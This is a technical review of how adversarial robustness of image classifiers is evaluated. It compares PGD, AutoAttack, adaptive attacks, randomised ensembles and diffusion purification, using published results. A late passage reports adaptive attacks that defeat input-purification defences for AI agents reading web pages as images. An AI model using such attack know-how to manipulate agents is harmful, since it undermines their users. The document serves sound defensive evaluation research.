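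| Model | APGD-CE | AutoAttack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.04% | 0.71 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74% | 59.53% | 2.21 |
| Rice and colleagues | 57.00% | 53.42% | 3.58 |
| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 57.07% | 43.48% | 13.59 |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.40% | 36.45% | 34.95 |
| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89.48 |

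Zhang and Xu's model scores almost 10 points higher than Carmon and colleagues' model under APGD-CE, but 23 points lower under AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at this limit. The four with the highest APGD-CE scores ranked 25th, 17th, 22nd and 16th under AutoAttack, while the 2018 model of Mądry and colleagues ranked 10th. Someone choosing a defence by its PGD score would therefore have picked a less robust model than one available since 2018.

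The gap was between 0.7 and 4.1 points for 16 of the 25 models and between 7.9 and 89.5 points for the other nine. PGD puts the 16 models in roughly the right order, though two whose APGD-CE scores are within about three points of each other could swap places. Among the other nine, even a gap at the low end of the range can reverse a ranking. MMA training, a method that tries to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary, scored 50.12% under APGD-CE, more than five points above the model of Mądry and colleagues, but 41.44% under AutoAttack, almost three points below it.

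Such reversals still appear in newer work. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compared two training methods designed, like MMA training, to move the decision boundary away from the images. The comparison used VGG-16, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The best version of the simpler method scored 49.26% under APGD-CE and 0.13% under AutoAttack. The more complex method, DyART, scored 33.52% and 33.24%.

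The simpler method estimates the distance to the boundary with class i as

(z_y − zᵢ) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓzᵢ‖₁

and trains the network to increase it, but treats the denominator as a constant when computing the training gradient. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART does better because it computes this gradient more accurately. One way the cruder gradient could do harm is by inflating the logits. Rescaling the logits leaves the estimate unchanged, as it does in FAB-T. But with the denominator held constant, the training gradient still favours larger logits, and large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. This would explain a high APGD-CE score without real robustness, though it would take a test with rescaled logits or another loss to confirm it.

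The gap also undermines some of the paper's conclusions. Brooks and colleagues recommend a period of ordinary training before the simpler method starts, because it raised that method's APGD-CE score from 14.29% to 27.64%. The AutoAttack score was 0% in both cases, so the change shows no sign of making the network more robust at this limit.

### Which attack lowers the score?

A tester with scores from several attacks can look for the change to the attack that lowers robust accuracy most. The next table allows this comparison for five models that Croce and Hein tested. From left to right, the columns change the attack's settings, then its loss, then whether it targets chosen classes, and finally add FAB-T and Square Attack. APGD-CE had one run, and untargeted APGD-DLR had five restarts. All scores are robust accuracies in per cent.

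| Model | Published | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR, untargeted | APGD-T | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues (2019) | 32.32 | 8.16 | 4.54 | 1.13 | 0.28 |
| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 55.0 | 57.07 | 44.56 | 43.50 | 43.48 |
| MMA training | 47.18 | 50.12 | 50.26 | 41.74 | 41.44 |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 71.40 | 49.40 | 37.54 | 36.45 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 31.27 | 32.34 | 18.50 |

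**Weak settings.** The robust accuracy of Mustafa and colleagues' model is 24 points lower under APGD-CE than the published figure, and it is very sensitive to the attack's step size. With cross-entropy loss, 100 iterations and five restarts, plain PGD gave 17.04% with steps of ε/10 and 4.39% with steps of 2ε.

For the adversarially trained model of Pang and colleagues, accuracy under attack falls 12.5 points when DLR replaces cross-entropy, and hardly at all after that. Extra restarts explain little of this drop, since APGD-CE with five restarts still gave 55.91%. APGD-T and APGD-DLR also follow gradients, so their success means that the logits have usable gradients that cross-entropy was hiding. In general, a high APGD-CE score with a much lower APGD-T score suggests that the loss is responsible for the gap. But APGD-T also targets each class in turn, so separating the two effects requires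 the untargeted DLR score.

The model trained with MMA shows why the target class matters. Changing the loss doesn't change its score, but aiming at chosen classes lowers it by 8.5 points. An untargeted attack on this model presumably moves towards classes that can't overtake the correct one within the perturbation limit, as in the linear example of Gowal and colleagues. This would also explain why rescaling the logits in cross-entropy, which Yu and colleagues tried on the same model, left a gap of more than 7 points. Zhang and Xu's model has both problems. Changing the loss lowers its score by 22 points, and aiming at chosen classes lowers it by another 12.

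**The gradients themselves.** For k-winners-take-all, the largest drop after the published score comes at the last step. FAB-T broke nothing (79.28%), while Square Attack's 20.44% was 12 points below the best gradient-based attack in AutoAttack. A lead that large indicates masking. (Later attacks lowered the model's accuracy further.)

Square Attack is normally weaker than APGD-T on CIFAR-10. On the 15 models with small gaps and some real robustness, robust accuracy was 7 to 10.3 points higher under Square Attack than under APGD-T. On MNIST, Square Attack often beats APGD-T even on models with ordinary adversarial training, so a small lead there isn't evidence of a broken defence.

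Testers can also compare Square Attack with APGD-CE alone. Square Attack beat APGD-CE on five of the nine CIFAR-10 models with large gaps and on none of the 16 with small ones, so the comparison gave no false alarms. But it missed one of Wang and Zhang's (2019) models, which had a gap of almost 30 points, because Square Attack did even worse than APGD-CE on that model.

The combined score can also be clearly lower than every individual score when the attacks fail on different images. For a randomised ensemble by Bao Wang and colleagues (2019), APGD gave 48.81% with cross-entropy and 49.37% with DLR. Square Attack was far weaker, at 78.61%, but the combined score was 45.56%, so more than 3% of the images withstood the best single attack but fell to another. This gives the tester reason to try more attacks, since there may well be vulnerable images that all of these attacks missed.

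### How training can open a gap

The models above differ in architecture, loss and training method, so it is hard to tell what caused each gap. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found large differences between networks that differed only in their random seed. TRADES training minimises

CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second is the largest KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) that an attack can create between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. The weight β sets how much the second term counts.

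Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255, with β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. They classed a network as unstable if its accuracy under 10-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. Seven of ten seeds gave unstable networks. The table compares one stable and one unstable network (accuracies in per cent).

| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
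|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 23.93 | 21.28 | 21.67 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 19.24 | 18.85 | 19.20 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable network has better clean accuracy and a better PGD score than the other network, but only half its robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A researcher choosing among networks by PGD score would pick the unstable one. On this network, accuracy under APGD-CE is 9.5 points lower than under PGD-10, so ten fixed steps were too few or badly sized. Accuracy under Square Attack is well below that under any of the gradient-based attacks, which indicates masking. Accuracy under AutoAttack is lower still because the attacks fail on different images.

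How often this happens depends strongly on the settings. With a learning rate of 0.1, these are the numbers of unstable networks out of ten:

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 3 and a batch size of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 reduced the number from ten to zero. The number of classes also seems to matter. On CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 256, only one of six networks was unstable at β = 1 and none at higher values.

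All of these runs used a constant learning rate, whereas most training recipes lower it during training. When Li and colleagues cut it at epochs 100 and 150, none of the three networks trained at β = 3 was unstable. If 70% of networks were still unstable, the chance of getting three stable ones would be only about 3%, so the schedule probably helps at β = 3. It didn't help at β = 1, where all three networks were unstable and averaged 28.80% under PGD-10 and 4.82% under AutoAttack, so the main danger with an ordinary schedule is a low β.

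Li and colleagues trace the problem to the second term of the loss, the KL term, which compares the network's two outputs and never uses the label. Training can reduce this term by making the network robust, or by shaping the loss so that the training attack no longer finds a large difference. In some unstable epochs, the network classified the perturbed training images more accurately than the clean ones. The KL term's gradient also spiked when the instability began, while the cross-entropy term's gradient stayed fairly steady.

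To detect this during training, they measure how far PGD is from having converged. Let x′ be the point where the attack stops and g the gradient of the loss there. Ignoring the bounds on pixel values, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

FOSC = max (x + δ − x′)·g = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

where the maximum is over all δ within the limit. It is the largest further rise in the loss that a linear approximation at x′ predicts. In the earlier two-variable example, BIM's first step led to (0.04, 0.04), where the gradient was (−0.2, 0.8). FOSC there is 0.1 × 1.0 − 0.024 = 0.076, so the attack still had room to improve. At BIM's final point, (−0.1, 0.1), it is 0. But it is also 0 at (0.1, −0.1), the local maximum where PGD got stuck and failed. A high FOSC shows that the attack stopped too early or couldn't settle, while a low one doesn't show that it found the best perturbation.

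Their remedy was based on a few networks that recovered on their own after one unusually large training step. At the end of each epoch, the training code computes FOSC on validation images. If it exceeds a threshold, the code adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch to provoke a similar step. The code also doesn't save networks whose FOSC is too high. With the same seeds that had produced unstable networks, the remedy reduced the average gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack from 14.7 points to 4.5, close to the 4.3 points of regular networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, so the networks themselves became more robust. The saving rule may explain part of the improvement, because it would reject the worst epochs even without the added noise.

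Fast adversarial training saves time by using a one-step attack, but the network can overfit to that attack. Mądry and colleagues observed this with FGSM, and researchers now call it catastrophic overfitting. The failure is obvious enough that PGD detects it without AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that an ImageNet network trained with FGSM at ε = 6/255 had 48.55% clean accuracy and 0.08% accuracy under 50-step PGD.

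The paper's own method avoids this collapse by adapting the norm of the training step to each image. Its CIFAR-10 networks still have a large gap at ε = 8/255, scoring 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The paper attributes the lower score to AutoAttack's combination of several complementary attacks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same combination took only 0.7 to 4.1 points off the APGD-CE scores of most models in the 2020 tests. One-step training doesn't always produce a large gap either, since a fast-trained network by Eric Wong and colleagues (2020) had a gap of 2.7 points in those tests. A useful next check would be whether a targeted attack or a gradient-free one accounts for the 9-point gap. The AutoAttack results also support a smaller claim for the method, whose lead over N-FGSM, an older fast method, is 0.8 points, with standard deviations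 of about half a point over three seeds.

### What the size of the gap leaves open

A small gap doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the model may have almost no accuracy under either attack. One by Alvin Chan and colleagues (2020) had 93.79% clean accuracy, 2.06% under APGD-CE and 0.26% under AutoAttack, a smaller gap than that of the far more robust model by Carmon and colleagues. High scores under both PGD and AutoAttack don't prove robustness either, since a defence would get them if it spoiled the gradients and also withstood Square Attack's short random search.

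A large gap may only mean that the original attack was weak. Pang and colleagues (2019) published scores of 34.0% and 30.4% for two ensembles of three networks at ε = 0.02, against 1.02% and 0.00% under AutoAttack. APGD-CE alone gave 5.02% and 0.18%, so a better attack on the same loss removes almost the whole gap. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found the same with plain PGD. They repeated the original test of this defence with its 10 steps and measured 48% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. With 100 steps, it was 0%. The ensembles lacked robustness, but they did not mask their gradients in a way that hindered an ordinary attack.

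### Finding the cause without more attacks

Component scores show where PGD went wrong only after the tester has run the other attacks. Pintor and colleagues tried to find the cause from the PGD run itself. They propose six indicators, each with a repair:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | Replace the faulty operation with a smooth approximation in the backward pass |
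| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more at random points very close to the image | Average the loss over many random changes |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial perturbation but returned a later point that isn't one | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
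| Transfer failure | The result fools the simplified model that the attacker used, but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

Silent success is a common programming fault. Doldo and colleagues noted it in three libraries, and Pintor and colleagues found it in a fourth, Torchattacks.

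They then repeated the original tests of seven defences that other researchers had already broken or that reject suspicious inputs. Each test used 100 images. These are the results for six of the defences (robust accuracy in per cent):

| Defence | Original attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Repaired attack | Main indicators in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 | Unavailable gradients |
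| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
| Ensemble of Pang and colleagues (2019) | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Incomplete optimisation |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues (2019) | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 | Transfer failure |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure |

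The seventh, k-winners-take-all, fell from 67% to 9%. As a control, they also ran 100-step PGD on an undefended network, which scored 0%, and on an adversarially trained one, which scored 48%. None of the indicators responded in either case.

Cross-entropy works and DLR fails on the detector and deep neural rejection, the reverse of the usual pattern. When an input is unlike the training data, deep neural rejection gives all classes nearly equal scores, which makes the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small and saturates the loss. So a low APGD-CE score next to a high APGD-DLR score points to a problem with the loss just as much as the more familiar reverse. A tester who had switched to DLR because it does better on average would have reported 68% for a detector with almost no robustness.

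The indicators need less computation than Square Attack. RobustBench flags a model if its score is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient-based attacks, but Pintor and colleagues object that this check can miss a flawed evaluation because black-box attacks often fail too. Their own evidence is also limited. They chose most of the defences because the original tests were known to be wrong, so the study is stronger evidence that the indicators detect familiar failures than that they detect unfamiliar ones. Two control models are too few to estimate how often the indicators give false positives, and with 100 images, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a test which triggers no indicator can still overstate robustness, much as a program can pass all its tests and still have bugs.

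In August 2026, Durgule studied whether the path of a PGD attack reveals how robust a model is. Durgule trained three copies of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training, and the other two were adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Durgule then ran one 20-step PGD attack from a random start on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per network, and recorded the loss at each step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 if they have the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles) and the step at which the network first gave a wrong answer.

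| Network | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 | Gradient similarity at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00% | 0.00% | – |
| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% | 0.758 |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% | 0.198 |

The average loss at the end of the attack was nearly the same for the two adversarially trained networks, 0.388 and 0.440. We should expect similar losses, because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably distinguish robust models from weaker ones, but bases this on a 60-point difference in robust accuracy at ε = 0.2. The step at which each network first fails separated them more clearly, though this measure is close to robust accuracy itself, because the images that never fail in 20 steps are the ones that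 survive the attack.

The gradient similarities are more informative, because they differ greatly between two networks with almost equal scores at the same limit. Durgule concludes from this that a robust network doesn't need well-aligned gradients. But in the unstable TRADES networks that Li and colleagues studied, the alignment between the gradients at different steps of PGD dropped sharply when masking set in. Durgule tested robustness only with PGD, so part of the 68.24% score of the network trained at ε = 0.2 could come from masked gradients. Running Square Attack on the images that survived PGD would be a quick way to check.

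## When does AutoAttack itself overstate robustness?

AutoAttack overstates robustness when all four of its attacks fail on images that have adversarial perturbations. This mostly happens when a defence adds something to an ordinary classifier, such as random noise or a network that cleans up the image first. An adaptive attack, which a tester designs for one defence with full knowledge of how it works, can then give a much lower robustness score.

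Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, go further and argue that no automated tool can evaluate every defence comprehensively. They circumvented thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, but they often reused one that had broken an earlier defence. This still matters because AutoAttack is still widely used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a September 2026 paper on a new defence, calls it the standard tool.

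### What an adaptive attack adds

Croce and Hein had tested AutoAttack on four of the same thirteen defences. It did about as well as the adaptive attacks on the two by Tianyu Pang and colleagues. ME-Net, which discards random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 18.2% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15% under the adaptive attack, a small difference given that the AutoAttack score comes from 1,000 images. AutoAttack did much worse than the adaptive attack only on k-winners-take-all.

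The rest of the thirteen defences are harder to test automatically. Five of them detect adversarial perturbations and reject the input, and AutoAttack cannot search for an image that both fools the classifier and gets past a detector. One detector, "The Odds are Odd", adds random noise to the image and checks whether the logits change more than they would for a clean image. Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image from another class and perturbed the input until its logits matched that image's, so that the logits also changed under noise as a clean image's would. This lowered the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%, and averaging over the random noise lowered it to 0%.

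Most of the successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. EMPIR, for example, classifies inputs by a vote among three networks with different numerical precision. A vote count is hard to optimise because it changes only when a network changes its prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran ordinary PGD on the result. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, whereas the original paper reported 13.5% at ε = 0.1, which allows perturbations about three times as large.

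They also point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For AutoAttack, a small change to the model of Chan and colleagues would be enough. The model's accuracy is 0.26% under the full ensemble but 71.43% under Square Attack alone. The change is a first step that rounds every colour value to the nearest 1/255. CIFAR-10 images already consist of such values, and Square Attack moves them by exactly 8/255, so the rounding affects neither the clean images nor Square Attack. But the rounding has a derivative of zero, which leaves both versions of APGD and FAB-T without a gradient. Accuracy under AutoAttack would therefore rise to roughly 71%. An attacker who knew about the rounding could ignore it when computing gradients, and accuracy would probably return to almost zero.

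### k-winners-take-all under stronger attacks

AutoAttack left the k-winners-take-all model with 18.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Square Attack was the most effective of its four attacks, so Croce and colleagues ran it with 30 random restarts instead of one, using up to 150,000 queries per image. This lowered accuracy to 7.40% without a new attack method.

The output of k-winners-take-all has jumps that make the gradient at one point a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack to smooth out these jumps. They made 20,000 small changes to the image, measured the loss after each, and combined the results into an estimate of the overall slope nearby. PGD followed this estimate for 100 steps. On an adversarially trained model with k-winners-take-all, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves on its own.

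The attack needs at least two million forward passes per image, about 200 times as many as AutoAttack uses in total. The 0.16% is also for a different network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, while the 18.50% and 7.40% are for a DenseNet-121. The DenseNet's lowest score on RobustBench is still 7.40%. The smoothed gradient would probably lower it further, but the leaderboard lists no such test.

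### MeanSparse and the neural-ODE defence

RobustBench lists two robust accuracies for each model: the AutoAttack score and the "best known" score, which is the lowest from any evaluation it has on record. The two are nearly identical for most models. The table shows three exceptions on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at ℓ∞ 8/255, with robust accuracies in per cent. Each adds a component to an adversarially trained model that has its own entry.

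| Added component | AutoAttack | Best known | Base model alone, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 71.07 |
| Neural ODE, on a WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28 | 64.20 | 66.56 |

Going by AutoAttack, the components raise robust accuracy by 1.0 to 4.7 points. Going by the best known scores, all three models are less robust than their base models, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. The first MeanSparse model would lead the leaderboard with its AutoAttack score, but it ranks second, behind its own base model. The neural-ODE model drops from fifth place to sixteenth. (The newest entries on this leaderboard date from 2024.)

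These figures remove the evidence that the components help, but they don't prove that the components do harm. All of them are upper bounds, and a stronger attack could lower the base models' scores too.

In both cases the stronger evaluation still used APGD, but with a better gradient. MeanSparse replaces internal values that are close to their average with the average itself, which blocks small changes and also sets the derivative there to zero. The testers avoided the zero derivative by using a smooth approximation in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues had done for shattered gradients. For the neural-ODE model, they ran APGD on the base model and tried the resulting images on the full defence. This transfer attack works if mostly the same perturbations fool the model with and without the added component.

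A neural ODE computes part of a network's output by solving a differential equation numerically. Its gradient can be computed with the adjoint method, which numerically solves a second differential equation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested the same defence on a different base model, which had 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the neural ODE added, accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76% using gradients from the adjoint method and 49.28% using ordinary backpropagation through the solver. Changing only the source of the gradients therefore turned an apparent gain of about 4 points over the base model into a loss of about 4.

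### RobustBench's entry rules and AutoAttack's warnings

Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench to exclude most of the models on which AutoAttack is likely to fail. Entries have to meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input must in general not be zero. Otherwise only gradient-free attacks work directly, and they are usually weaker.
- The model must be deterministic. Randomness makes every gradient estimate noisy, and even averaging over many draws isn't always enough.
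- The model must not run an optimisation procedure each time it classifies an image. Backpropagating through such a loop is difficult or very expensive, and testers usually need a loss made for that defence.

RobustBench's organisers admit that these rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them if a reliable standard test for the excluded models appears. The rules also affect what we can infer about AutoAttack from RobustBench. Further attacks rarely change AutoAttack's scores there by much, but the organisers selected the models partly because AutoAttack works on them.

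AutoAttack's code warns users whose models seem to break one of the three rules. For models that pass, it also warns if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three white-box attacks. Croce and colleagues chose this test after seeing the k-winners-take-all results, where the reduction was more than 10 points.

RobustBench marks the k-winners-take-all and neural-ODE scores as potentially unreliable, but neither of the MeanSparse scores. The warning can easily miss mild masking in an adversarially trained model. On such models for CIFAR-10, Square Attack typically leaves accuracy at least 6 points higher than APGD-T does. If a new component weakens APGD by two or three points, APGD is still much stronger than Square Attack, which has few images left to break. Yet two or three points can change which model ranks first. An adaptive attack is therefore worth trying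 even when there is no warning, especially if the defence adds a component with an unusual derivative.

### Randomised defences

Against a randomised defence, attackers usually average the gradient over K random draws r₁, …, r_K:

g = (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓL(x, y; rₖ)

Averaging the gradient over random draws is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. Suppose three equally likely draws give gradients of 5, −1 and −1 for one colour value. Their average is 1, so raising the value increases the expected loss. But two of the three gradients are negative, so a sign attack that uses one draw per step will lower the value more often than it raises it.

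For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step in APGD and had Square Attack keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 forward passes. They left out FAB because it returns images so close to the decision boundary that the next random draw may undo the error. The "rand" version in the AutoAttack package runs only the two untargeted APGD attacks.

Croce and Hein's most striking result was on JEM-10, a classifier by Will Grathwohl and colleagues (2020) that first applies ten random refinement steps to the image. Its robust accuracy fell from a published 47.6% to 9.92%, without averaging. They saw that randomness hardly affected JEM-0, the version without refinement steps, so they attacked JEM-0 with the ordinary deterministic attacks and reused the perturbed images on JEM-10. This shortcut was sensible, but it was also a small adaptation to the defence, based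 on looking at how it worked.

Averaging is often unnecessary. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) studied defences that randomly transform the image before classifying it, and found that most aren't random enough to withstand even standard PGD. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found something similar for random ensembles, which pick one of three networks for each prediction. PGD without averaging lowered the accuracy of an ensemble of three ordinary ResNet-18 networks from 92% to 2% on CIFAR-10, because a perturbation that fooled one network usually fooled the others.

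They then built ensembles from adversarially trained models with three different architectures and attacked them at ε = 8/255. Accuracies are percentages measured on 500 images.

| ε in training | PGD on each network separately, average | PGD on the ensemble | AutoAttack on the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30 | 64 | 29 |
| 4/255 | 47 | 67 | 42 |
| 8/255 | 52 | 64 | 47 |

Here PGD made the ensembles look 12 to 34 points more robust than their members. AutoAttack with averaged gradients removed this apparent advantage. So averaging matters when the gradients from different random draws point in different directions, and AutoAttack can handle that case if the individual networks have useful gradients.

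### A differentiable model that defeats gradient attacks

Boytsov and colleagues also found a case where the gradients aren't useful. They put a small denoising network in front of an image classifier and adversarially trained only this front end, for at most one epoch and with a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. The front end is an ordinary convolutional network with a skip connection from its input to its output, a design that normally helps gradients flow. It has no rounding or randomness, which are common causes of unhelpful gradients, and its output is almost identical to its input.

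The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of three models with such a front end. None of the classifiers was adversarially trained, and without the front end, PGD alone reduces their accuracy to about 0%.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | APGD and FAB-T | Square Attack | PGD with the front end left out of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
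| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97 | 96 | 85 | 1 | 0 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 82 | 79 | 48 | 21 | 0 |

In the last column, PGD still attacks the full model but takes its gradient from the classifier alone. This works because the front end hardly changes the image.

A function can return nearly its input and still ruin the gradient. For example, f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(5000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, about a quarter of one colour step, but its slope, 1 + 5 cos(5000x), varies between −4 and 6 and is negative for about 44% of inputs. An attacker who follows this slope goes the wrong way almost half the time, while one who assumes a slope of 1 does fine. Boytsov and colleagues don't show that their front end has exactly this shape, but they checked for numerical errors and found other signs of gradient masking, such as some images surviving attacks even at ε = 1, which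 places no limit on the perturbation.

On a single model, Square Attack exposes the problem, and AutoAttack would give a warning. Combining three such models into a random ensemble removes this protection. Square Attack compares two scores to decide whether to keep each change, and in a random ensemble those scores may come from different networks. For the ResNet-18 ensemble on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 74% under Square Attack and 70% under averaged APGD followed by Square Attack, but 3% under PGD that left out the front end.

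Adversarial training of the classifier made the overestimate larger. With a classifier trained at ε = 2/255, the single model had 92.4% accuracy after all the gradient attacks and 41.0% after Square Attack, but only 15.2% on images transferred from the bare classifier. The random ensemble had 90.8% after averaged APGD and Square Attack, but only 18.2% under the transfer attack. Sampling error on 500 test images can't explain gaps of more than 70 points.

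RobustBench would reject these ensembles because they are random. But people also run AutoAttack on their own models. If a model is randomised, the package shows a warning that Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss. The warning suggests using the "rand" version, which contains only gradient attacks. Anyone who followed that advice with these ensembles would have reported a robust accuracy above 90%.

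### Diffusion-based purification

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes DiffPure, which adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. The model removes the noise step by step, ideally along with the perturbation. Computing full gradients takes a lot of memory because the defence makes many passes through a large network. The original evaluation ran both the standard and "rand" versions of AutoAttack and reported the lower score, because the standard version was sometimes stronger even though the defence is random.

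Lee and Kim compared AutoAttack with plain PGD on two such defences. PGD took 200 steps and averaged 20 gradients at each, on 512 CIFAR-10 images. These are the robust accuracies in per cent:

| Defence | Limit | AutoAttack | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 63.60 | 46.84 |
| ADP | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 59.53 | 33.48 |
| DiffPure | ℓ2 0.5 | 81.70 | 79.45 |
| ADP | ℓ2 0.5 | 79.57 | 73.32 |

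PGD gave the lower score every time, by as much as 26 points, which is the reverse of what happens on ordinary models. *ADBM* (2024) repeated the comparison with the same number of averaged gradients for both attacks, and PGD again gave the lower score under every threat model. The paper suggests that randomness may disrupt APGD's step-size rule, which is plausible. APGD keeps its step size only if at least 75% of the steps before a checkpoint raise the measured loss. If noise hid the trend and each step were equally likely to raise or lower that loss, the chance of meeting this requirement at the first checkpoint of a 100-iteration run would be less than 1%. APGD would then keep shortening its steps because of noise, each time returning to a "best" point whose measured loss may have been high only by chance. PGD keeps its step size fixed and doesn't return to earlier points.

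The way the gradient was computed affected the result even more than the choice of attack. With gradients from the adjoint method, PGD left DiffPure with 74.38% robust accuracy. Lee and Kim got the 46.84% by backpropagating through a denoising process with fewer steps, which approximates the full process but fits in memory.

Treating the purifier's derivative as 1 is a poor choice here, although the same shortcut worked well on the front end of Boytsov and colleagues. It left DiffPure at 81.45% robust accuracy. For GDMP, another diffusion-based defence, it gave 75.59%, compared with 24.06% for PGD with gradients from the shorter process. This is probably because a purifier changes the image far more than that front end does, so its derivative isn't close to 1 even on average. A tester therefore needs to look at what the defence does to the image before choosing an approximation.

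These results make it hard to compare purification with adversarial training. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that adversarially trained models do better under PGD with averaging, and purification does better under AutoAttack. A table that uses one attack for every model will therefore favour one type of defence. *ADBM* uses AutoAttack for adversarially trained models and PGD with averaging for purification. Running both attacks on every model and keeping the worse score would be safer still.

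Later work has focused on computing better gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory cost and randomness, and computes the gradient in segments to save memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) uses a similar approach to obtain exact gradients, and notes that using approximate gradients may overstate robustness.

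The same paper describes an error in how testers count successes. Suppose a purified image is classified correctly in 95% of random draws. A tester who checks 200 candidate perturbations with one draw each, and counts any wrong answer as a success, will almost certainly record a successful attack even if the perturbations have no effect. This makes the defence look weaker than it is. MEFA avoids the error by treating the defence as a deterministic classifier whose output is the average over infinitely many draws, and estimating that average from repeated runs.

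Some of the lowest scores come from a different threat model. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version of DiffPure and for a one-step denoiser under DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis and colleagues (2025). DiffBreak makes smooth, low-frequency changes that look natural and that a denoiser tends to leave in place. These changes don't have to stay within an ℓp limit. The result is a problem for anyone relying on these defences, but it can't show that their AutoAttack scores at 8/255 were wrong.

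Simpler preprocessing also fails once the attacker knows about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. On 60 pages from a web shop, JPEG compression kept accuracy at 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence. An adaptive attack that approximated the gradient through the compression lowered accuracy to 8.3%. For a defence that added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%, even though the attack averaged only two noise draws per step.

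### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

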